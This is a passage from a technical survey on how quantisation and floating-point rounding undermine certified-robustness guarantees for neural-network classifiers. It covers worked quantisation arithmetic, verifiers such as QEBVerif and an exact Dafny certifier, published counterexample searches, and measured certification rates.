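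*Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes the scheme behind TensorFlow Lite, which runs networks on phones and other small devices. A layer with two inputs and one output illustrates the scheme. Its input activations are 1.23 and 0.48, its weights are 0.357 and −0.212, and its bias is 0.1, so its output in real arithmetic is 0.43735. The scales are 0.05 for the activations, 0.01 for the weights and 0.04 for the output, and every zero-point is 0.

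1. **Quantise.** The activations become the integers 25 and 10, and the weights become 36 and −21.
2. **Multiply.** The products are 900 and −210.
3. **Accumulate in INT32.** One unit in the accumulator is worth 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the layer stores the bias as the integer 200. The sum is 890, which represents 0.445.
4. **Rescale.** The layer multiplies the sum by M = 0.0005/0.04 = 0.0125 to convert it to output steps, which gives 11.125.
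5. **Round.** The result is 11.
6. **Clamp.** An unsigned 8-bit output must lie between 0 and 255, so 11 stays as it is. With a zero-point of 0, the lower limit also does the work of the ReLU.

The integer 11 represents 0.44, which is 0.00265 above the real-arithmetic output. The error was 0.00765 before step 5, so the last rounding happened to cancel part of the earlier rounding error. The error bound in a certificate cannot assume this cancellation.

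M is not an integer, but the layer can rescale without floating point. Jacob and colleagues write M as a number between 0.5 and 1 times a power of two, here 0.8 × 2⁻⁶. They store 0.8 as a 32-bit integer and apply the power of two by shifting bits. The stored multiplier has a relative error of at most 2⁻³¹, which is negligible next to the rounding in step 5.

Other operations may also add errors. Nagel and colleagues note that max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, needs no new rounding, whereas average pooling does, because the average of integers may not be an integer. The outputs of two layers must be on the same grid before they can be added. There is no single accepted way to handle outputs on different grids, so a verifier must model the method the system uses.

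### Rounding and saturation

Rounding a value inside a quantiser's range causes an error of at most half a step, s/2. A value outside the range saturates to the nearest end, so the error is its distance from that end.

Suppose calibration gives a range of −6 to 6. Signed INT8 has 127 steps on each side of zero, so s is 6/127, about 0.047, and the half-step is about 0.024. Signed INT4 has 7 steps on each side, so s is about 0.86 and the half-step is about 0.43. If some input in the perturbation ball produces an activation of 7.5, both formats return 6, an error of 1.5, or about 64 INT8 half-steps. Extra bits reduce rounding error but not saturation error, which depends only on how far the activation falls outside the range.

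Widening the range to 7.5 would remove the saturation but raise the half-steps to 0.030 for INT8 and 0.54 for INT4, making all other activations less accurate. An unsigned grid is better for activations that follow a ReLU because it assigns no integers to negative values. With a range of 0 to 6, its half-steps are 0.012 for INT8 and 0.2 for INT4.

The half-step bound also assumes that the system rounds to the nearest integer. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) defines the rescaling step with a floor, which always rounds down. A rescaled sum of 11.9 then becomes 11, and the error can approach a full step.

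Saturation causes no error if the real-arithmetic network contains the same clamp. The activation function ReLU6 replaces every value above 6 with 6, so if the quantised range also ends at 6, the real-arithmetic and quantised networks both turn 7.5 into 6. *Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhao, Liu and Li, 2020) traces the accuracy loss of integer networks to the quantisation of activations and puts such a limit on every neuron. It reports that choosing the limit is the main difficulty, because the choice trades quantisation error against the network's ability to learn. A certificate for the network with these limits needs no allowance for saturation, but one for the original ReLU network does.

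### Calibration and the perturbation ball

The range of the weights is known exactly once training ends, but the range of the activations depends on the input, so developers estimate it from data. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* compares three ways to do this. Max calibration uses the largest absolute value seen, entropy calibration chooses the range that loses the least information about the distribution of values, and percentile calibration clips a fixed share of the largest values, such as 1% when set to 99%. *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey, adds a method that minimises the mean squared error. Jacob and colleagues smooth the ranges seen during training with a moving average over thousands of steps, so a single extreme value hardly affects the result.

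Most of these methods accept some saturation even on the sample. Max calibration does not, but it covers only the inputs in the sample, and the ball around x contains many others. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has an activation of 5.7 at x and weights whose absolute values add up to 60. If every pixel may change by up to 0.03, the activation can rise by 0.03 × 60 = 1.8, to 7.5, when every pixel moves by the full 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign. Ordinary images are very unlikely to differ from x in this way, so a large calibration set may never produce such an activation, but an attacker can directly construct an input that does. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), a theoretical study of quantised networks, likewise treats sample maxima as empirical estimates unless a sound enclosure accompanies them.

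Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper limits on each neuron's value over all inputs in the ball. If the calibrated range ends at 6 and a neuron's upper limit is at most 6, the neuron cannot saturate for any of these inputs. If the limit is 7.5, the certifier has to allow for a clipping error of up to 1.5 at that neuron. In deeper layers the limits are loose, so the certifier may allow for saturation that no input in the ball causes. Developers could set the ranges from these limits instead of from data, but loose limits would make the quantisation steps needlessly large.

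Some systems choose the activation scales during inference. *VS-Quant* (2021) calls this dynamic calibration, as opposed to static calibration beforehand. A system that sets the range to the largest activation of the current input never saturates, but its step varies across the ball. The certifier therefore needs the largest step over the ball, which depends on the largest activation there, so dynamic calibration needs the same enclosure.

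### Separate scales for separate classes

A single scale for a whole weight matrix works badly when some rows have much larger weights than others. Jacob and colleagues report weight ranges that differ by a factor of more than 100 between output channels. If one row has weights of magnitude up to 1 and another only up to 0.01, an INT8 step of 1/127 leaves the second row with three possible values, −1/127, 0 and 1/127. Per-channel scales solve this by giving each row its own step.

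The accumulators then count in different units. This is harmless if the rescaling step brings all logits to one output scale. If each class keeps its own output scale, rounding alone can reverse the argmax, and the scales determine how large a margin it can overturn:

| Class | Logit | Scale | Logit ÷ scale | Integer | Value it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.04 | 0.10 | 10.4 | 10 | 1.00 |
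| B | 1.03 | 0.08 | 12.875 | 13 | 1.04 |

Class A leads by 0.01 in real arithmetic and trails by 0.04 after quantisation. Rounding moves each logit by at most half a step, which is 0.05 for class A and 0.04 for class B, so it cannot reverse a margin above 0.09 if neither logit saturates. Software that compared the raw integers without rescaling them could choose the wrong class at larger margins. A class A logit of 1.20 would become 12 and rank below class B's 13, despite a margin of 0.17.

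### Transferring a real-arithmetic certificate

A real-arithmetic certificate transfers to the quantised network if its certified lower bound on the logit margin exceeds 2D, where D is the largest deviation of any quantised logit from its real-arithmetic value anywhere in the ball. If classes A and B have different deviation bounds, D_A + D_B replaces 2D. This threshold cannot be lowered without further information, because A's logit may fall by its full bound at the same input where B's rises by its full bound.

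The argument works for any two networks with a proved limit on their difference. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) states it for pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. The paper also includes the converse, that the original network is provably not robust if an upper bound on the pruned network's worst-case margin is −2D or lower. If the margin is between −2D and 2D, we cannot tell from this comparison whether the original network is robust.

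A margin measured at x alone is not enough for a certificate. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) uses a margin condition at a single point to check that an input changed to produce a desired class still produces that class after quantisation, which is a sound conclusion about that one input.

How large D is depends heavily on which real-arithmetic network the certificate describes. For one logit, write w and x for the exact weights and activations and w̃ and x̃ for the quantised ones. The difference splits into two parts,

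w̃·x̃ − w·x = w̃·(x̃ − x) + (w̃ − w)·x.

The first part comes from rounding the activations and the second from rounding the weights. In one example, the last layer has 100 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights between −0.5 and 0.5, and the absolute quantised weights of each class add up to 20. The network in this example does not round the logits again, and the earlier layers add no error.

| | INT8 | INT4 |
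|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights, at most | 0.197 | 3.57 |
| Rounding the activations, at most | 0.039 | 0.67 |
| Margin needed, original weights | 0.47 | 8.5 |
| Margin needed, quantised weights | 0.078 | 1.33 |

In both formats, most of the deviation comes from the weights. As after a cast to FP16, the certifier can avoid this part by computing its real-arithmetic bound for the network with quantised weights, so that D only has to cover the activations. Even then, a single INT4 layer requires a margin of 1.33, and a deep network would carry each layer's error forward and possibly enlarge it.

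D must also be proved rather than measured. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs (proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement) that a network passes a certification check. PANDA quantises the network's computation and the check. Its output bounds differed by single-digit percentages from those of CROWN, a verifier based on linear bounds, and it certified every claim that CROWN certified. *Certified but Private* acknowledges, however, that accepting a PANDA proof does not establish that the quantised network is robust, because nothing proves a limit on this difference in bounds.

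### QEBVerif: bounding the difference layer by layer

A simple way to bound the deviation is to compute an output interval for each network and subtract one from the other. This gives poor results, because it allows one network to be at its highest and the other at its lowest, even though both receive the same input. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, track the difference itself through the layers. For each neuron, before the activation function,

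new difference = w̃ × (difference from the previous layer) + (w̃ − w) × (real activations) + difference of the biases ± half a step.

The verifier evaluates the right-hand side with intervals. The half-step allows for rounding in the hidden layers, and the last layer has no half-step because it only rescales its sums.

The activation function then changes the difference, since the real network applies a ReLU while the quantised network also clamps at an upper limit. A real neuron may be always on, always off or able to be either, and a quantised neuron has six possible patterns, so the method distinguishes 18 combinations. If both neurons always pass their values on unchanged, the difference does not change. If the quantised neuron can saturate, the bound includes the effect. For example, if it always saturates at 6 while the real neuron lies between 6.5 and 7.5, the difference lies between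 −1.5 and −0.5.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, without biases. The hidden neurons have weights (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.7, 0.8), and the output has weights (0.3, 0.7). Four-bit quantisation with a step of 0.25 rounds these to (1.25, −0.25), (−0.75, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.75). The inputs are integers from 0 to 15. The real-valued network divides them by 15 and the quantised one by 16, which introduces a small difference before the weights are applied.

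Take the input (9, 6). The real network receives 0.6 and 0.4. Its first hidden neuron computes 0.64 and its second −0.10, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the output is 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.192. In the quantised network, the first hidden sum is (5 × 9 − 6)/16 = 2.4375 steps, which rounds to 2 and represents 0.5. The second is negative and becomes zero. The output is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the error is 0.067. Zhang and colleagues give this as the largest error over the nine inputs that differ from (9, 6) by at most 1 in each coordinate. With quantised weights and floating-point activations, the largest error is 0.044, and it occurs at a different input:

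| Input | Real network | Only weights quantised | Weights and activations quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 6) | 0.192 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| (10, 5) | 0.220 | 0.176 | 0.1875 |

At (10, 5), rounding the activations reduces the error from 0.044 to 0.0325, so a worst-case input for the network with only quantised weights may not be a worst-case input for the fully quantised network.

The figure of 0.067 also depends on how the system rounds ties. At (9, 5), the first hidden sum is exactly 2.5 steps. If the sum is rounded up to 3, the error is 0.0085. Debbas and colleagues define rounding so that ties go to the even integer, which is 2 here. The error is then 0.071, larger than at any of the other eight inputs.

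Zhang and colleagues work through the difference analysis by hand for the larger region, in which each coordinate may change by 3. Before activation, their difference intervals for the two hidden neurons are −0.194 to 0.133 and −0.204 to 0.123, and most of that width comes from the half-step of 0.125. The second real neuron never exceeds 0.2 and the quantised neuron cannot be negative, so the quantised neuron can be at most 0.2 below the real one, which raises the lower limit from −0.204 to −0.2. The difference interval at the output is −0.245 to 0.118.

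The region has 49 inputs, few enough to check one by one. The actual differences range from −0.152 at (6, 8) to 0.002 at (6, 9), so the bound overstates the largest error by about 60%. Applying plain interval arithmetic to each network separately and then subtracting gives bounds of −0.354 to 0.330.

QEBVerif also has a symbolic version, which expresses the bounds for both networks in terms of the inputs before subtracting them, so that shared dependence on the inputs can cancel. The resulting bounds are usually tighter, though they can be looser at four bits, where the rounding terms are large. When neither version proves the required limit, the tool passes the problem to an exact integer-programming solver.

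Debbas and colleagues use zonotopes for the same task. Handling rounding and clamping separately would add two noise terms per neuron, so they enclose the combined staircase between two parallel lines, which adds only one. For values that stay inside the range, the lines have slope 1 and lie half a step above and below the exact value. For a neuron whose value ranges from 10 to 20 steps on a grid that ends at 15, the slope is 0.53 and the half-width is 1.45 steps. Possible saturation therefore makes this enclosure nearly three times as wide, even though the quantised neuron can only take values from 10 to 15.

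### Bounding one logit is not enough

For classification tasks, QEBVerif checks the error bound only for the logit of the class that the real-valued network predicts. This limits how far that logit can fall, but the argmax also depends on how far the other logits can rise. Suppose the real-valued network's logits are 2.0 for A and 1.9 for B, and QEBVerif proves that A's logit moves by less than 0.01. If B's logit rises by 0.2, the quantised network predicts B. Even a very small error bound on the one logit therefore does not transfer a robustness certificate from the real-valued network to the quantised one.

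Zhang and colleagues first define a more general property that limits the error of every output, and this property does fit the transfer rule. The difference analysis can also bound the margin directly, because the margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, with each weight equal to the difference between the two classes' weights. The small network can illustrate this if its existing output is treated as class A and a class B is added with weights (0.25, 0.5), which are already on the grid. In the region of 49 inputs, bounding the logits separately allows A to fall by 0.245 and B to rise by 0.095, so the margin may fall by 0.340. When the margin is bounded directly, the first hidden neuron's error cancels because it has the same quantised weight in both classes, and the margin can fall by at most 0.096.

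### Verifying the integer network directly

A verifier can also prove robustness for the integer network instead of the real-arithmetic one. Lechner and colleagues do this by propagating intervals through the integer operations in the order the network performs them. In the two-input layer from the start of the section, let the activation integers range from 24 to 26 and from 9 to 11. The weighted sum is centred at 690 with a half-width of 36 + 21 = 57, so with the bias it lies between 833 and 947. Rescaling gives 10.41 to 11.84, and the floor in their definition gives 10 to 11. Rounding to the nearest integer would give 10 to 12.

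The verifier only has to apply rounding, clamping and the usual activation functions to the two ends of each interval, because these operations preserve order. It then makes the same final check as ordinary interval bound propagation, with a strict inequality, so ties do not matter.

Transferring a certificate from the original network and verifying the quantised network directly differ most when activations saturate. If a neuron's value lies between 5.7 and 7.5 and the range ends at 6, a transferred certificate must allow for an error of up to 1.5. In direct verification, the clamp narrows the interval to between 5.7 and 6, so saturation tightens the bound. Direct verification also requires no assumption about calibration, and it can certify a quantised network at inputs where the original network is not robust.

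Verifying the integer network directly also has drawbacks. Intervals lose the relations between neurons, and rounding can widen a narrow interval considerably. For example, rounding down turns the interval from 2.9 to 3.1 into 2 to 3. Linear bounds keep the relations but, as Lechner and colleagues point out, are less suited to the flat steps of an integer network. The proof also applies to only one set of scales and rounding rules, so a developer who recalibrates has to verify the network again, whereas a transferred certificate only needs a new D.

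A ball of integer vectors contains finitely many inputs, unlike a ball of real vectors. Lechner and colleagues give a complete verification procedure for this setting, meaning that it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Checking each input separately is rarely practical. For example, if each pixel of a 784-pixel image may change by one integer step in either direction, the image has 3⁷⁸⁴ (about 10³⁷⁴) variants. Exact verification can require an extremely large amount of computation in the worst case.

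At INT8, transferring a certificate from the network with quantised weights requires a margin of 0.078 for the 100-input layer, which is less than the slack in the earlier examples. At INT4, the required margin is 17 times as large, so direct verification looks like the better option.

### Where floating-point error comes back

Integer addition is exact, so the order of the terms does not matter as long as nothing overflows. This removes a major difficulty for floating-point verifiers, and Zhao and colleagues name consistency across platforms as a benefit of integer-only networks. The product of two signed INT8 values is at most 16,384, so an INT32 accumulator can add at least 131,071 of these products without overflowing, while a 16-bit accumulator could overflow after two.

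The effect of overflow depends on the hardware. If the accumulator wraps around, the order of addition makes no difference, and the result is correct whenever the final sum fits. If it saturates, the order matters. A saturating 8-bit accumulator with a maximum of 127 computes 100 + 100 − 100 as 27, but returns 100 if it subtracts before adding the second 100.

Many systems also keep their scales as floating-point numbers. If such a system rescales in FP32, a sum that should equal 10.4999998 steps becomes 10.5, the nearest FP32 value, and may then round to 11 instead of 10. Measured from the real-arithmetic value, the error is 0.5000002 steps instead of 0.4999998, so a transferred certificate needs only a tiny addition to D. The effect on direct verification is larger, because the deployed network's integer differs by a full step from the one the verifier computes. Either the verifier has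 to widen the interval slightly before rounding, or the system has to use a rescaling method with exact rules. Scales that are powers of two, which Nagel and colleagues describe, reduce rescaling to a bit shift but allow less choice in the range.

Developers often test quantised networks by simulating them on floating-point hardware, using values that lie on the integer grid. Nagel and colleagues call this an approximation of the fixed-point operations on the device. A certificate or an attack computed in simulation applies to the simulated network, and it carries over to the device only if the simulation and the device produce the same integers.

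When only the weights are integers, the network still computes its dot products in floating point. A network with INT4 weights and FP16 activations first converts each weight to FP16 by multiplying it by its scale. This multiplication may need rounding, but the certifier can treat the rounded result as the exact weight. The activations need no calibration and do not saturate at a chosen limit, but the network has all the rounding terms of an FP16 network, and Murray's conditions on the accumulation format and on overflow apply to it. For this reason, *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* argues that the label "4-bit network" does not specify how the network is executed. A proof also needs the activation format, the accumulator width, the rescaling and rounding rules, and whether values saturate or wrap around.

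## Constructed counterexamples to real-arithmetic certificates

A counterexample to a certificate is a pair of inputs, x and x′, where the certifier has certified x at radius ε, x′ lies within ε of x, and the deployed network puts the two inputs in different classes. One such pair disproves the certificate, and anyone can check it by running the network on both inputs and measuring the distance between them.

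Researchers look for counterexamples where certificates are most likely to fail, so finding one does not show how often certificates fail. A search's success rate means little unless we know whether the search could vary the input, the radius or the network's weights. A failed search does not prove that a certificate is true.

### Images with a verified margin near zero

Murray credits Jia and Rinard with first showing that rounding in a network's execution leads complete verifiers to issue false certificates. They attacked MIPVerify, which expresses the robustness question as an integer program and solves it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. A complete verifier has no conservatism, so only the slack protects its certificates from rounding error.

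For some robust inputs x, the smallest margin in the ball around x is barely above zero. This minimum changes continuously as x moves. It is positive at a robust input of one class and negative at any input of another class, so it takes every small positive value somewhere between them. Where it equals 10⁻⁹, the real-arithmetic network is robust, but an error of 10⁻⁸ in the deployed margin is enough to change the class.

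Jia and Rinard found such inputs by dimming photographs and scanned digits. They multiplied every pixel of an image by a factor between 0 and 1 and searched for two factors less than 10⁻⁷ apart, where MIPVerify reported robustness at the higher factor but not at the lower. They then used the verifier to find an input with nearly the smallest margin in the ball around the image at the higher factor. Finally, they made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of this input and kept each change that lowered the deployed margin. This last step works because rounding error varies erratically between neighbouring inputs. Changing a single pixel by less than a millionth made the logits fluctuate, even when no ReLU switched on or off.

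They used two small convolutional networks trained to resist attacks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network they took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified and ran the search against five PyTorch implementations of the convolutional layers. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases:

| Convolution implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
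|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of the 82 successes. All five implementations ran the same weights in FP32, so the number format alone does not determine which certificates fail.

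Most of the unsuccessful searches never got close enough to the boundary, either because the verifier ran out of time or because its arithmetic differed too much from the implementation's. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the deployed margin was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ before the random changes began. In 18 of these, the margin was already negative, so no random changes were needed.

Looser bounds gave some protection against false certificates. The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the 32 dimmed ones, whereas MIPVerify certified all 64. But when Jia and Rinard also chose the weights, they built a small network for which CROWN's certificate was false under all five implementations.

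These experiments don't establish whether a false certificate comes from the verifier, the network or both, because Gurobi computes in FP64 and introduces rounding errors of its own.

### Rounding in a computed radius

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, concentrate on the certifier's errors. Their simplest target is a linear classifier, which predicts one of two classes from the sign of w·x + b. The distance from x to its decision boundary is exactly

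R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

so this certificate has no conservatism at all. A program that computes R in floating point gets a slightly different number. If that number is too large, some inputs just across the boundary lie inside the certified radius.

The attack moves x towards the boundary by the computed radius. It then tries thousands of neighbouring perturbations, changing each coordinate by at most two floating-point steps, to find one that changes the class and is no longer than the radius. Measuring a perturbation's length also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues count successes by two criteria. The weak criterion uses the length computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the strong criterion uses a proven upper bound on the true length.

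| Target | Weak criterion | Strong criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
| 45 linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, highest rate | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Digit classifiers with at least one success | 44 | 11 |

The rate is 50% because rounding makes the computed radius too large about as often as too small. In a separate check with interval arithmetic, the radius was too large in about half of the trials. For one MNIST digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful perturbation had a computed length of 333.6087764918924.

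The figures under the strong criterion are better evidence against the certificates, because a success under the weak criterion may only mean that the software slightly underestimated the perturbation's length.

Jin and colleagues also tested verifiers for neural networks, using only the weak criterion. They moved each test image in steps of 10⁻⁵ until its class changed, then ran the verifier on the original image with exactly that distance as the radius. β-CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a very small network. A verifier based on integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 on an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons. Unlike Jia and Rinard, who dimmed their images, Jin and colleagues left the test images unaltered and chose a separate radius for each, so that it reached just past the decision boundary, where a small numerical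 error matters most.

Jia and Rinard reject claiming slightly less than the verifier reports, such as ε = 0.09999 after verifying ε = 0.1, because nothing proves that the reduction is large enough. Jin and colleagues show that even subtracting 0.1 from a computed radius can fail. With input values in the billions, the radius they computed for one linear classifier was wrong by up to about 1,000. They instead compute the radius with outward-rounded intervals and report the lower end, which reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero under both criteria.

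### A certifier that computes exactly

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, remove the certifier's rounding by performing the Lipschitz check in exact rational arithmetic. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code, so the guarantee applies to the program itself as well as to the method it implements.

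Tobler and colleagues had found three faults in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues that uses the same method. The first was an ordinary programming error that made L far too small for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the layers of a non-robust MNIST network in a way that hardly changes its true Lipschitz constants. The earlier certifier then reported a verified robust accuracy (the share of test images both correctly classified and certified) of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. Attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which it had certified. The second fault made the certifier accept any output whose logits were all equal, even though the corresponding input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Only the third fault came from floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding reduced L to zero for networks with very small weights.

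The earlier certifier also estimated spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above because multiplying a matrix's transpose by the matrix squares the spectral norm, and the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

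For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the spectral norm is √2 (about 1.414) and the Frobenius norm is 2. Multiplying the transpose by the matrix gives a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Its Frobenius norm is 2.83, and the square root of that, 1.68, is a tighter upper bound than 2 on the spectral norm of the original matrix. Repeating the step gives 1.54, then 1.48. At each step, the certifier truncates the numbers to 16 decimal places and adds a proven bound on the truncation error.

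Under the theorem, if the certifier accepts an output vector, then every input for which the network's exact output is that vector is robust at ε. In practice, the vector comes from the deployed network and usually differs slightly from the exact output, so the theorem's premise does not hold. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. Their certifier makes no rounding errors, so any counterexample to its certificates must come from rounding in the network.

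They tested it on three fully connected ReLU networks without biases, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, at radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. On MNIST it certified 95.74% of the test images, and attacks showed that at most another 1.72% could be robust. The Lipschitz check therefore rejects few robust images for this network, but these percentages do not measure how far the certified images are from failing.

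### Counterexamples at very small radii

Murray, a co-author of the exact certifier, used it to test whether the Lipschitz check is conservative enough to compensate for rounding in the network. His first search varied both x and ε. It started from a test image and used DeepFool, a standard attack, to find a nearby input across the decision boundary. It bisected the line between the two until it found an x that the certifier accepted for a radius equal to its distance from x′, a point that the deployed network put in another class. It then moved x outwards to find the largest radius at which this still held.

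Murray's search found counterexamples for all three networks in all three formats he tried. He stopped after 30 for each combination and rechecked every pair in exact arithmetic.

| Format | Radii of the counterexamples | Unit roundoff u | Radii as multiples of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.9 to 45 |
| FP32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.7 to 34 |
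| FP16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.8 to 18 |

In every format Murray tested, the counterexamples have radii from about one unit roundoff to a few tens of it. The largest radius in FP32 is about 1/70,000 of 0.141, the standard radius for CIFAR-10 and the smallest of the three standard radii. The largest in FP16 is about 1/16 of it. Murray did not test BFloat16, whose unit roundoff is eight times that of FP16. If the pattern continued, its counterexamples would have radii of up to about 0.07, half the CIFAR-10 radius. This extrapolation assumes that the network rounds every operation to the format, as in his tests. Hardware that accumulates in FP32 would make smaller errors.

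Such counterexamples exist because the conservatism of the check shrinks with ε while the rounding error does not. Let s be the slack at x, and let c be the conservatism, which is L·ε minus the amount by which the exact margin really falls between x and x′. If e and e′ are the rounding errors in the deployed margins at x and x′, then

deployed margin at x′ = s + c + e′ − e.

The class can change only if e − e′ is at least s + c.

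Suppose L is 2 and the exact margin falls by 1.5 per unit of distance towards the boundary, so c is 0.5 × ε. If e − e′ is 10⁻⁶, a certificate at ε = 10⁻⁶ can fail for any x with slack below 5 × 10⁻⁷. At ε = 0.3, c is 0.15, so e − e′ would have to be 150,000 times as large for the certificate to fail, even for an input with no slack.

### The search at standard radii

Murray's second search used ordinary images at the standard radius, which a user of the certifier is more likely to ask about. For every test image that the certifier accepted at that radius, about 22,500 across the three networks, he looked for another image in the ball that the FP32 network classified differently. Both images had to have 8-bit pixel values, as ordinary image files do. The search used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most favours another class and pulls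 it back whenever it leaves the ball. It took 200 steps from each of five starting points.

It found no counterexamples for the three networks as trained. The restriction to 8-bit pixels also rules out all the FP32 counterexamples from the first search, because two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255 (about 0.004) apart and those counterexamples had radii of at most 2 × 10⁻⁶. This argument doesn't cover inputs that don't lie on such a grid, or an FP16 radius of 0.009, which is large enough to include other 8-bit images.

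Murray then ran the same search on altered versions of the networks, with large biases that cancel in real arithmetic. In the MNIST network he added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and a compensating bias to the output layer. FP32 numbers of that size are 1/16 apart, so a hidden value of 0.40 becomes 1,000,000.375. The output layer's sums also round at this larger scale. The compensating bias removes the million but leaves the rounding errors, which are about a million times as large as before.

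The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier's L was the same and the margins were almost the same, so it accepted nearly as many images, 9,549 out of 10,000. Some of those certificates were now false:

| Network | Standard ε | Refuted, as trained | Refuted, altered | Share of the altered network's certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
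| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower limits because the search may have missed other counterexamples.

The condition e − e′ ≥ s + c explains the contrast, because the alteration multiplied the errors by about a million but left the slack and conservatism almost unchanged. In the numerical example above, the error would grow from 10⁻⁶ to about 1, well above the conservatism of 0.15 at ε = 0.3. Whether a certificate could fail would then depend mainly on each image's slack.

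Tobler and colleagues specify and verify their certifier only for networks without biases, so their proof does not strictly cover the altered networks. But L does not depend on the biases, so the certificates still hold in real arithmetic and fail only because of rounding.

Murray also ran all these cases through his own certifier, which subtracts a bound on the network's rounding error. It rejected every input whose certificate the searches had refuted. For the altered networks, it certified nothing at the standard radii, including the 9,525 MNIST images for which the search had found no counterexample. Its bound for those networks is too large to separate true certificates from false ones.

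### Are the counterexamples contrived?

One can reasonably argue that these failures would not occur in ordinary use. The searches succeeded with dimmed images, radii chosen to end at the decision boundary, radii of a millionth, or weights altered for the purpose. Murray found no counterexamples when he fixed the image and radius and left the weights unchanged. In 2022, Jin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no certified-robustness system in actual use. Murray accepts that the exact certifier is sound in a practical sense for the three networks as trained, at standard radii and in FP32. He attributes this to the networks' tiny rounding errors, which the certifier does not check.

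A certificate is supposed to hold even when someone searches the ball for an input that changes the class. A user who only wanted to know how often ordinary inputs fail could run attacks on test images and wouldn't need a proof.

Altered weights are also a realistic threat when the network comes from someone else. Jia and Rinard describe an organisation that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network, and Tobler and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a model online and advertises its robustness. Accuracy tests would not expose the altered MNIST network, which lost only 0.07 percentage points, and a real-arithmetic certifier cannot distinguish it from the original. The problem extends beyond Lipschitz certificates. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on numerical precision or the order of summation, and every verifier they tested missed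 some of them.

The sceptic's view fits the evidence for developers who trained the network themselves, run it in FP32 and feed it 8-bit images, although failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. The view does not hold for weights from an untrusted source, because the attacker can decide how large the rounding errors will be.

Reduced precision is the least settled case. Murray searched at standard radii only in FP32, so the reassuring result is weak evidence about a network that rounds every operation to 16 bits. If an error of 10⁻⁶ in FP32 grew in proportion to the unit roundoff, it would become about 0.008 in FP16 and 0.07 in BFloat16. Errors that large could invalidate certificates with little slack, even if nobody had tampered with the weights.

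## Measured cost of sound certification in floating point

A certifier that accounts for the deployed network's rounding requires a larger margin than a real-arithmetic certifier, so it certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured this reduction by applying his check to complete test sets.

### Six networks and three modes

All six networks are fully connected ReLU classifiers produced by globally robust training, which trains a network to pass the Lipschitz check. Three are the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Tobler and colleagues. Murray trained the other three. Two of these recognise characters from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters, with 62 classes in the ByClass version and 47 in the Balanced version. The third is for HIGGS, a two-class particle physics task with 28 measurements per input.

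The certifier's three modes differ only in how they bound the rounding error. Standard mode uses only worst-case bounds. Hybrid-Centre mode replaces the worst-case deviation at x with one measured against an FP64 run, and Measured-Radii mode also takes tighter activation radii from that run.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified, whether or not the network classified them correctly. The real-arithmetic column does not account for rounding in the network.

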